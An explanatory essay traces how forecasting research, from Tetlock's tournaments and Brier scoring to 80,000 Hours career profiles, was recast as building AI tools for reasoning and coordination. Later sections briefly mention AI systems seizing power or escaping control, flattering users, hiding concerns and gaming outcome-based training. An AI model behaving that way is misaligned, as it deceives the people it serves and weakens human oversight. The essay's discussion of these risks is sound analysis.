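# AI for Human Reasoning: How Work on Forecasting and Collective Epistemics Was Recast Around AI

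## What was the work on collective epistemics before AI tools?

Collective epistemics refers to how a society or institution forms its beliefs, through its media, experts, markets and forums, and how accurate those beliefs are. In the 2010s, people who wanted to improve it mostly ran forecasting tournaments, set up prediction markets, or tried to get governments to reason more carefully. From about 2023, many of them began to describe their work as building AI tools that help people judge what is true, predict events and reach agreement. The methods for measuring success date from the earlier period, as do some of the doubts about the work.

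Longtermists were among the work's keenest supporters. They believe that future people matter morally, that there could be a vast number of them, and that protecting their prospects should therefore be one of our main priorities. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Longtermists most fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, perhaps through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or advanced AI. There is no statistical record of such events, so anyone who wants to estimate their probability has to use judgmental forecasting, which means assigning probabilities by judgment when a statistical model can't supply them. The people best placed to act on these forecasts mostly work in governments and large companies, so longtermists came to care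 about how those institutions make decisions.

*Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives an example from the charity's own work. The right advice depends on when transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive, which nobody knows. If it will arrive very soon, the charity should help experienced professionals move into AI safety, but if it is decades away, there is time to train students.

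Early research on such judgments was discouraging. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made about 29,000 predictions, on matters from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the growth of emerging markets. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that on questions looking up to five years ahead from 1988, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity, and the study had no public winners or losers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that its design did not push anyone to perform at their best. The study therefore left open how well people could forecast if they really tried.

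### Scoring a forecast

Answering it requires scoring forecasts, but much official forecasting is worded too vaguely to score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells a story from 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of working. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance of success", which he allegedly took to mean better than 30%. Vague wording also protects forecasters afterwards, since "it might happen" is compatible with any outcome.

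The error in a numerical forecast can be measured, usually with the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper in a weather journal. The score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

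Because the score squares the error, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability p but states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 80% therefore expects a score of 0.16 if she says 80%, and a worse score of 0.20 if she says 100%.

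Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. To check this, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with the share of its events that came true. Calibration is easy to achieve on its own. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people tell which days will be wet. They lack resolution, the ability to distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score combines both measures. It equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. In this town, that last term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the forecaster's score because her calibration error and resolution are both zero.

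### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 the US National Academy of Sciences urged intelligence agencies, in a report on intelligence analysis, to track how accurate their analysts' forecasts were. In response the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, launched a forecasting competition that ran until 2015. Five university groups each recruited their own forecasters and sent IARPA a probability every day for each open question. IARPA chose the questions and graded the forecasts with the Brier score. The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe.

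The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led, won the tournament. It was also an experiment, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to different kinds of training and ways of working. All the volunteers had a degree and had taken about two hours of tests, and most were American men. They got $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

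The more successful training module took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event in question had occurred among them. It also taught them to average the estimates they could find and to beware of overconfidence. Some volunteers forecast alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, some traded in a prediction market, and some joined online teams that shared news articles and argued over the evidence. For the second year, the project put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

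The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when in a question's life people made their forecasts. The project used the original form of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Scores on yes/no questions therefore run from 0 to 2 and are double those in the examples above. Someone who always forecast 50% would score 0.5.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
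|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone barely did better than chance. Superforecasters were about as accurate that week as solo forecasters were in the last week, when much of the news was already available.

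It is harder to say how much of this was talent. Sceptics had expected the superforecasters to slip back towards the average in their second year, as people who had only been lucky would, but they did not. However, they also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with about 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they had able colleagues and a flattering title. The project picked them for past success rather than at random, so its results cannot separate these causes. Tetlock and colleagues say an experiment is still needed to test how well the superforecasters would have done without the title.

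The evidence for training is stronger because it comes from random assignment. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a training module of less than an hour improved Brier scores modestly, by 6 to 11%, over the four years of the competition.

The project combined its volunteers' forecasts by algorithm for its official entry. The best algorithms beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other university teams by 40%. They were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds because the count includes the last days of each question, when the answer was often obvious. After two years IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. Most of the published analysis comes from the winning team, but IARPA wrote the questions and kept the scores, and IARPA (2017) later announced that it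 was releasing the forecasts for anyone to reanalyse.

The forecasters were also well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts from three years and found overconfidence of about 3% overall and 1% among people who had both training and a team. But in the first two years, forecasts of 100% made in the early days of a question came true only about 70% of the time, mainly because people did not go back and revise them.

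Even so, the forecasters were sometimes surprised. In September 2011 they were asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the two-point scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A good method will still do worse than a weaker one on some questions, so it has to be judged over many.

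### Turning many judgments into one number

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. The Good Judgment Project used an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. This improved accuracy by about 35% over plain averaging, a larger gain than the project got from training or from teamwork.

The algorithm pushes the average forecast away from 50% because forecasters often know different things. If three people each say 70%, and each has a different piece of evidence, then someone who had all three pieces would be more confident than any of them. The algorithm turns the probabilities into odds, averages those on a logarithmic scale, and raises the result to a power that it estimates from past data. With a power of 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and 70% becomes about 84%. Whether this reliably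 helps is disputed. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cites an expert who thought later data made the gain look like a fluke.

Prediction markets combine people's forecasts through prices. People trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the contract costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 75% likely expects to make 15 cents by buying, and her purchase nudges the price up. Traders who think the event is less than 60% likely will sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles when nobody sees a profit worth taking, and one can then read it as the crowd's probability. Traders who know more or care more stake more money, so their views have more influence on the price.

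In theory, then, markets should be hard to beat. The project tested this by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, either in markets or in polls where they stated probabilities. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues report in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* that market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers weighted and adjusted the forecasts as described above, especially early in long-running questions. A crowd can therefore be accurate without money, provided that someone tracks its members' past accuracy.

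The public platforms use both approaches. Polymarket and Manifold are markets, where people bet money on Polymarket and Manifold began with a play currency. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities, rewards them mainly with reputation, and combines their forecasts, weighting them by track record. All of these platforms depend on having enough active forecasters, and for many topics there were few. A market price also comes without reasons, so an official can watch it move and have no idea why. A large enough bet can give someone a motive to bring about the event.

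### The case for better institutions

In October 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours began recommending this kind of work as a way to improve the world. Its announcement, *New problem profile* (2017), opens with the invasion of Iraq. US intelligence had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, though the phrase could as easily have meant 70% or 80%. 80,000 Hours argues that if better methods could prevent mistakes like that, they would help with many problems at once, including ones nobody has noticed yet. It also mentions a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. If that is right, a better probability estimate would have changed very little.

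The full profile, by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, recommended four kinds of work: testing promising techniques properly, inventing new ones, getting important institutions to adopt the best, and steering money towards all of this. The techniques included Tetlock's methods, calibration training, prediction markets, and the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds in order to move towards consensus. *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional*, a Spanish translation of the profile as it stood in about October 2022, has a telling example of why testing mattered. Thousands of articles discussed scenario analysis, the practice of imagining several possible futures to curb overconfidence, before anyone published an experiment, in 2005, on whether it made predictions more accurate. In that experiment it did not. (The Good Judgment Project later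 found some benefit from a scenario module, though less than from training in probability.)

By then the profile also estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people worked full-time on the interventions it favoured, depending on how one counts. It estimated that making important institutions' decisions nearly as good as humanly possible would raise the expected value of the future by 0.1% to 1%, and that doubling the effort would get about 1% of the way there. Together, these figures imply that doubling the effort would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.001% and 0.01%. A longtermist would still consider that an enormous amount, but the figures are guesses, and it is hard to see what observation would have corrected them.

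Even sympathisers found the area hard to define. Moss, Clayton and Green, volunteers who were trying to organise the area and had plans for 2021, noted that the profile never defined the "key institutions" it wanted to improve. They wanted those institutions to make technically better decisions and to adopt goals closer to those of effective altruism. An institution can do the first without the second, since an accurate forecast is just as useful to an institution with bad aims.

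The charity rewrote the profile in about 2023, some time before it published a newer one on AI tools. The rewrite keeps the estimate of 100 to 1,000 people but omits the one about the value of the future. It also covers the governance of AI companies, voting reform and ways of representing future generations. The people 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed a lot about what was best to work on, so the charity is more hesitant about this area than about AI safety or nuclear risk. It also takes seriously the objection that, if one problem is much more urgent than the rest, it is probably better to work on it directly than to improve decisions in general and hope that this helps with that problem.

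### What remained unproven

Two doubts bore directly on why longtermists cared about forecasting. The first was whether it worked over long periods. The tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average in the first two years. Superforecasters apparently predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 100 days away, which is a real improvement but still far short of a decade. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years, and AI Impacts quotes him as saying that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Forecasters also learn slowly from long-range questions. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts will see few results in a career, whereas the tournament's volunteers saw dozens a year.

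To get around this, Tetlock proposed breaking a large, vague question into smaller ones that resolve soon and bear on it. One might replace "will AI transform the economy?" with questions about next year's investment and employment. But somebody still has to judge how strongly the small questions bear on the large one, and forecasters' scores on the small questions don't show whether that judgment is right. In 2023 the charity still considered it unproven that anyone could forecast such matters, or events more than a few years away, much better than chance.

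The other doubt was whether decision makers would use the forecasts. The US intelligence community had sponsored the tournament, but in November 2015, just after it ended, the National Intelligence Council recommended that analysts choose from seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each tied to a range of probabilities. These phrases were clearer than "a fair chance" but coarser than what the tournament had found useful, since rounding superforecasters' predictions even to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. In 2019 Mellers and colleagues still described numerical estimates as the exception in intelligence work.

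The obstacles were mostly not technical. New methods take effort immediately and bring benefits later, if at all, and officials often have incentives that work against accuracy. Before 2023, the charity could say little about the extent to which better forecasting improved decisions inside large institutions. It thought it plausible that overcoming bureaucratic barriers mattered more than developing better techniques.

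## How did this work become "AI for human reasoning", and how much carried over?

In 2020, some forecasters were already trying to automate parts of their reasoning. From 2024, a few longtermist writers made this idea central to their plans for better collective epistemics, and said it was urgent because advanced AI was coming. They kept much of the older work on forecasting and added tools for negotiating and for checking that others keep their promises. They wrote largely for people who might found an organisation to build such tools.

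### Ought and Elicit before 2023

Ought was a non-profit machine learning lab that aimed to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". Until the end of 2019 it experimented with factored evaluation, in which people judge the answer to a hard question by splitting the evaluation into small pieces. It then built Elicit, a tool for judgmental forecasting. Forecasters could use Elicit to turn their beliefs into probability distributions, track how their beliefs changed, work on predictions together and get alerts when a prediction market moved.

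In *Judgmental forecasting today*, Ought (2020) admitted that users still did most of the work. The lab planned to automate the reasoning gradually, using forecasters' corrections to keep the software close to how each of them wanted to think. It also saw forecasting as a test case for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought thought that beating human forecasters would probably require unproven methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. If people could safely hand forecasting to such a system, they might be able to hand over other kinds of thinking too.

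Elicit grew out of the existing forecasting community. In 2020 Metaculus ran questions to help El Paso County, Texas, plan its coronavirus response, and rewarded people who built tools for forecasting on a larger scale. According to *2020 forecasting in review*, Ought won first place with a tool called Ergo, then partnered with Metaculus and developed Elicit. When Elicit's makers introduced it on Metaculus, they described a forecaster who thinks an event is more likely in the 2020s than in the 2030s but doesn't know how likely it is in either decade. They hoped to add a way for people to enter a partial belief like that and leave more of the remaining reasoning to the machine.

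By the end of 2021 Elicit had become a tool for finding, summarising and classifying scientific papers, and about 1,500 people used it every month. Ought still hoped to help with long-term forecasting. Developers can train a system on outcomes by rewarding it when its final answer is right. That works for next month's oil price, but nobody will know whether a forecast about 2060 is right in time to train on it. Ought proposed to supervise the process instead, by breaking a task into steps that people understand and checking each one. The lab thought this would also be safer, since a system that learns only from outcomes may find ways to score well without doing what people want. The proposal addresses the shortage of feedback that had troubled long-range forecasters but doesn't remove the problem, because a forecast can be wrong even when people find every step reasonable.

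Ought also wanted AI to become more helpful for research, planning and long-term forecasting than for persuasion, military robotics or keeping people engaged. This is a case of differential technology development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive first. The later writers relied on the same idea.

When Ought posted its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Ought replied that Elicit could only have a large effect on capabilities if it were very useful, in which case it would also be very useful for safety. But far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so a tool that helps everyone equally could still widen the gap. Ought partly accepted this, saying it would concentrate on supporting safety researchers but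 was not yet doing that very well. The reader also doubted that better planning would make powerful actors more careful, since so few of them had cared enough about pandemics, even though that risk was reasonably predictable.

### From a slow remedy to an urgent one

In 2021, some people in effective altruism who wanted to make humanity wiser saw AI tools as one option among many, alongside rationality training, online education, forecasting platforms, protections for journalists and brain-computer interfaces. Because habits and institutions change slowly, they could accept that such work would do little good if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, came within five years. From 2024, supporters of AI tools gave the possibility of early AGI as a main reason to start.

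The researcher Lukas Finnveden first published the list *Project ideas* in January 2024, and Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle the arrival of advanced AI, updated it in 2025. Finnveden thanks Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, for many of the ideas. One is that careful investigation will take much less effort with AI. Society can usually agree on a question when the evidence is overwhelming, and AI might be able to gather such evidence on much harder questions. Developers might also make AI systems more reliably honest than people, though Finnveden adds that this may require significant progress on alignment.

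AI systems are also easier to test than people. A researcher can take a language model whose training data stops at a known date and ask it about events after that date, but she can't make a human expert forget the last two years. If one way of using the model keeps getting such questions right, that is some evidence that the same method will do well on questions nobody can answer yet.

Finnveden expects AI to do harm as well. It could become far better than people at persuasion. People may let AI assistants filter what they read, and some will ask for protection from views they currently find repugnant, including correct ones. If people leave all their decisions to AI, they can hold false beliefs without losing money or influence, so they have less incentive to reason well.

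Finnveden argues against waiting until AI can work on these problems itself, because nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse a problem before it can cause one. Trust also takes time to earn. At present nobody knows which side a careful AI system would support in many political controversies, so people on both sides might agree to give its findings some weight. Once the findings are known, people who dislike them have a motive to call the method unreliable.

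The projects on the list vary a lot. One is an organisation that would write thorough public reviews of the evidence, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for charities, but would use AI to cover many more subjects. Another is a non-partisan government agency, modelled on the US Congressional Budget Office, that would use AI to advise legislators and officials on policy. Finnveden also suggests laws against manipulative uses of AI in political campaigns, an idea with no obvious origin in the forecasting tournaments.

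Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pitched the idea to entrepreneurs in May 2024 in *The most interesting startup idea I’ve seen recently*. He had come across it on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that February, and he too credits Shulman with suggesting it first. Todd argues that anyone who expects AI to advance quickly should build tools that improve as AI does, so that faster AI progress also makes the tools improve faster. This answers the worry about early AGI that had counted against slower ways of making society wiser.

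Todd imagined such an organisation might start in a commercial field like finance, where it could earn money and credibility. It could then offer political leaders a free version for everyday questions. They would already be using the tool if they suddenly had to make a huge decision about AI regulation. Todd still saw this as part of the older cause, which 80,000 Hours recommended independently of AI.

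He acknowledged that no one had worked out much of this. He had no developed proposal, and he warned that the next generation of leading models could make a product obsolete. The only research result he mentioned was that GPT-4, then a leading language model, forecast quite well after some extra training. That result doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with the model's help.

Both writers worry about making AI more dangerous. Finnveden prefers projects that get better answers out of existing models over projects that make the models more capable, since a misaligned AI could use its extra capability to seize power. Todd similarly thinks it is less risky to find ways of telling when existing models are truthful than to develop new models specifically for forecasting.

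In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that even if AI systems could give excellent advice, people might need to do a lot of work before society could test and trust it. He said they would also want honest advice to gain influence faster than disinformation and manipulation do.

80,000 Hours published a profile of the area, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, in September 2025. It drew extensively on Forethought's article "AI Tools for Existential Security" and recommends Todd's post and Finnveden's list as further reading. In a later Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden again credits Shulman and lists earlier work by Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and had written about forecasting with language models. These writers were reading and thanking one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than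 if they had reached the same view separately.

### The two profiles side by side

80,000 Hours now has two profiles on better decisions, an older one on institutions and a newer one on AI tools. Each links to the other, and the charity says the institutions profile makes the broader case and predates the rise of generative AI.

| | Institutions profile | AI tools profile |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Events are hard to predict, and bureaucracy and incentives get in the way of good decisions | People get facts wrong, fail to foresee problems, or fail to cooperate |
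| Remedies | Forecasting methods, prediction markets, structured techniques, reform of companies and governments | AI tools for fact-checking, forecasting, ethical reasoning, negotiation, verification and controlled sharing of information |
| Intended users | Governments, large funders, international bodies, companies with risky technologies | Key institutions, with wide access for everyone else |
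| People it wants | Researchers, officials, consultants, grantmakers | Founders, engineers, product and operations staff, people inside institutions |
| Deadline | None | Before AGI arrives |
| Rating | "Recommended" | "Sometimes recommended" |

The two diagnoses overlap but emphasize different problems. Both mention COVID-19. In the institutions profile, 80,000 Hours asks why the United States went so long without reliable rapid tests, and says reformers would need detailed knowledge of its bureaucracy to find the bottleneck. In the AI tools profile, 80,000 Hours cites the world's poor response to early warnings about COVID-19, along with decades of ignoring climate scientists and wars that all sides later regretted.

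The wars matter because they broaden the argument to include failures of cooperation. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often choose war over a less damaging settlement because they have trouble sharing information or making promises the other side can rely on. Better forecasts would do little to make those promises more reliable. Two governments might agree exactly on how a war would go and still fight it if neither trusted the other to keep a peace deal.

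80,000 Hours also raises different concerns in the two profiles. In the institutions profile, "perhaps the main concern" is that organisations may not adopt better methods. In the AI tools profile, it answers three objections: that companies will build the tools anyway, that the work might speed up dangerous AI, and that people might misuse the tools. It treats adoption mainly as work to be done, and wants people to help institutions fit the tools into their existing procedures. It doesn't return to the possibility that officials have reasons not to use an accurate tool.

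Prediction markets were an old idea that had never become mainstream, so 80,000 Hours had to consider whether the lack of commercial interest showed that they didn't work, though it suspected that American gambling law was part of the reason. AI tools, by contrast, attract so much commercial interest that a charitable project may make no difference. 80,000 Hours replies that people can still get a tool built some months sooner, or build one that few customers will pay for. Traders will pay for forecasts of share prices, for example, but hardly anyone will pay for a tool that helps people reason about ethics.

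80,000 Hours gives AI tools the lower of the two ratings. It told readers that they might do even more good in one of its top priority areas, and that it could not recommend this work as widely as work in more mature fields. Zershaaneh, who announced the profile for the charity, wrote that it would be excited to see hundreds more people take this path but did not think it a good option for everyone. The charity adds that it may be underrating the area, since some researchers, including those at Forethought, want far more people than that to do this work.

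In April 2025 the charity 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. That June it removed institutional decision making from its list of the world's most pressing problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that this was a "meta" problem, one about improving people's ability to solve other problems, and that such problems were hard to rank against the rest. The charity said it still thought the topic was very important. By March 2026 the list included AI tools for better decisions among the newer problems connected with AI.

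AI tools for better decisions look just as "meta" as work to improve institutions' decisions, and the charity doesn't explain the difference in those terms. The most likely explanation is that it has a new focus and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI.

How much seems to have changed also depends on which version of the institutions profile one compares with the new profile. The earlier version mostly promoted forecasting, structured analytic techniques and behavioural science. A member of the charity's staff who posts as ardenlk rewrote it and said the earlier text sounded too confident. The rewritten version covers voting reform and company governance, which have no counterpart among the AI tools, so it looks further from the new profile than the earlier version did.

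### What stayed and what was new

Forecasting and the ways of testing it carried over most directly. Human forecasters sometimes practise by "pastcasting", or answering old questions whose results they don't know. This works badly for famous events, because people remember what happened. Finnveden's proposal to question a model about events after its training data ends is much the same exercise, except that the tester can control what the model was trained on. If developers could sort all of a model's training data by date, they could train it in chronological order, stopping now and then to ask for the probability of a later event and score the answer. The model would then get far more practice than any volunteer got in the IARPA tournament.

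Work on combining judgments continued too, and Finnveden's later reading list includes research on pooling the forecasts of several language models. Rewards and tournaments matter less, however, because a language model, once trained, needs no money or reputation as an incentive and can produce a forecast whenever someone asks. A company could build one into the software it uses to plan budgets or estimate how long a project will take, tasks for which nobody would have thought to hold a forecasting tournament.

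The problem of how to recognise good reasoning on a question with no known answer also carried over. 80,000 Hours raised it in the institutions profile and pointed to two research programmes on it, one run by IARPA and one by Tetlock. Finnveden discusses the same problem in philosophy and ethics, where there is often no answer against which to check the tool's output. He suggests finding methods that work on questions with known answers and then applying them to the others. For instance, researchers might train a system to spot arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, and then use it in moral debates. Finnveden is optimistic about this, but nobody could check directly whether the system still worked in those debates.

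The coordination tools are the clearest addition. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI negotiator that simulates thousands of hours of bargaining and tries out many possible deals before it proposes one. AI systems might also monitor whether countries or companies keep an agreement. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, but that might be easier than trusting each other's inspectors. What the charity calls structured transparency could let a government find out whether a rival was building a dangerous weapon without learning anything else. The older work had touched on agreement through the Delphi method, which helps a group of experts converge. But that work dealt mostly with disagreements about facts, whereas negotiators may agree on the facts and want different things.

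The deadline is also new. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so governments might have months for decisions that once took years. A tool's value would then depend heavily on when it arrives. If tools for verifying agreements came a few months earlier, AI developers might settle important safety commitments before they built dangerous systems. The charity compares this with mRNA vaccines. Scientists had shown by the mid-2000s that the underlying technology worked, but the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

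The shift from reforming institutions to building tools was only partial. In its institutions profile, 80,000 Hours suggested becoming a programme manager at IARPA, joining a ministry, or training organisations as a consultant. For AI tools, it advises readers to consider founding a project, because few jobs exist. It also sees an advantage over efforts to slow AI down, because anyone can start building a tool without the consent of officials or companies. But institutions still have to agree to use the tools, so 80,000 Hours also encourages some readers to join government agencies and international bodies, as it did before, to help introduce the tools later.

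Some of the same people appear in both the institutions profile and Todd's 2024 list of five existing projects. The profile names Tetlock first among its researchers, and Todd's list includes his laboratory. The profile's specialists in the Delphi method and structured techniques, and its behavioural science consultancies, are not on Todd's list. It instead includes FutureSearch, a company that uses AI for forecasting; Danny Halawi, a Berkeley researcher on forecasting with language models; and Ought and Elicit. The list was short and Todd asked readers for additions, so these absences don't show that the specialists and consultancies had left the field.

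### Four organisations before and after

Ought was nearly dormant by the time Todd listed it. In September 2023 it announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Ought, 2023). Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million, so two of the five projects on Todd's list, Ought and Elicit, had largely the same people behind them. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

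When Elicit moved from the non-profit Ought to a new company, the staff and stated mission mostly stayed the same, but the legal form and funding changed. When discussing its plans for 2022, Ought had said that as a non-profit it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Its board later judged that Elicit could grow faster if it could raise money, and that this was the best way to pursue the mission. The board members who approved the sale, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had no conflicting interest in the new company, and they took legal advice and an independent valuation. Elicit had already changed its product and shifted its focus from forecasters to researchers reading scientific papers. The best-known AI-first project had therefore moved away from forecasting before Finnveden and Todd wrote, so they can't have prompted the move.

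Metaculus added AI forecasters to its existing work. In 2020 it ran competitions among people. One compared its forecasters with experts on infectious disease, and the forecasters generally did better. Another, with Ben-Gurion University in Israel, rewarded the best arguments as well as the best forecasts. In 2024 Metaculus opened a competition for forecasting bots, AI systems that answer forecasting questions without human help. It could use the questions and scoring it already had. Language models still seemed to make few of the forecasts elsewhere on the site.

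At the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, AI changed how people use Squiggle, a programming language the institute had already built for estimates made of ranges and probabilities. Someone planning a project might enter ranges for the number of staff and their pay, and Squiggle would calculate how likely different total costs were. In SquiggleAI, a later tool, a language model writes the estimate. Users no longer have to learn Squiggle to get a first draft, but they still have to judge whether the model's assumptions make sense.

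The Forecasting Research Institute has changed at least what it spends its money on. 80,000 Hours had described it as designing and testing forecasting techniques, with a focus on getting policymakers and non-profits to use them. The institute has since said that most of its funding went to work on AI or automation. Researchers who ask human experts when AI will reach some milestone are applying the old methods to a new subject, while those who test whether software can make the forecasts are studying a possible replacement for the experts.

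## Why would such tools help with advanced AI in particular?

Better forecasts would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Anyone who wants to build AI reasoning tools because of advanced AI has to explain why AI makes good judgment more valuable, or more urgent, than usual. Most of the explanation comes from an essay that Lukas Finnveden wrote for Forethought in August 2024, and from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The argument has five premises:

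1. Most AI catastrophes would be unforced errors by people who do not want them.
2. Better understanding would prevent some of these errors.
3. People can make the tools arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
4. The tools help good outcomes more than bad ones.
5. Early gains in understanding make further gains easier.

The case for building the tools now depends on the first four. If the fifth is true, early work is worth more than its direct effects.

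### Catastrophes as mistakes

Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI taking control from humanity comes from unforced errors, in which people lose through their own mistakes rather than an opponent's skill. The vast majority of powerful people don't want an AI takeover, but many of them underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, his probability of a takeover would "more than halve". He takes a similar view of human extinction, which hardly any powerful people want. He strongly suspects that the rest could stop those few from causing it.

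This estimate is one person's judgment, and the change he imagines is much bigger than the arrival of a good tool. A world where people generally had well-calibrated beliefs about such a disputed question would probably also have more careful companies and better politics, and some of the drop in his estimate may be due to those. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of takeover is 20% and universal good calibration would lower it to 9%. If a tool got people a tenth of the way there, and the benefit were proportional, it would lower the risk by about one percentage point, which a longtermist would still consider very valuable.

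Some catastrophes would not be mistakes in this sense. The head of an AI company might correctly believe that her next system has a one in ten chance of escaping control, and build it anyway because a rival is about to build something similar. 80,000 Hours mentions what a company stands to lose if it slows down alone, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, say that AI developers seem to have strong incentives to push forward. Better forecasts do little to make rivals trust each other's promises, which is one reason to build tools for negotiating and for verifying treaties as well as tools for understanding. Someone who uses AI to seize power isn't making a mistake either, because she gets what she wanted. The first premise therefore fits accidents much better than races or coups.

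### Whether understanding would change what people do

In a podcast about the 2025 article, Vaintrob gives COVID-19 as an example of a disaster that better advice could have made less severe. Ventilation mattered, yet schools kept their windows closed. She doubts that any political party benefits when its own voters die, so even AI advisers with partisan leanings might have found measures that both sides wanted. But researchers could check claims about ventilation against what happened in actual buildings, whereas it may be impossible to settle whether a new AI system would resist human control until someone has built it.

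*Anti-Slop Interventions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about "slop" (convincing but wrong output from AI), includes a harsher objection. Suppose developers ask their AI systems to solve alignment, and the systems can't. According to the objection, it makes little difference whether the systems produce slop or admit that they don't know, because people can convince themselves without AI's help that they have solved alignment, and will go on to build superintelligence either way.

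*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, by a writer who signs as Ben, describes AI advisers that would work through the likely results of different policies. Ben hopes that good advisers would notice if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, were likely to get out of control, and would recommend against it. But Ben also warns that developers have an incentive to train their systems not to express concerns about AI development, and that systems may tell users what they want to hear. If different groups consult different systems, the groups with cautious advisers may hold back while others race ahead.

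Ben compares that last failure to a stag hunt turning into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, everyone is glad to cooperate as long as the others do, while in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Correct advice that reaches only some of the competitors could therefore leave the careful ones worse off.

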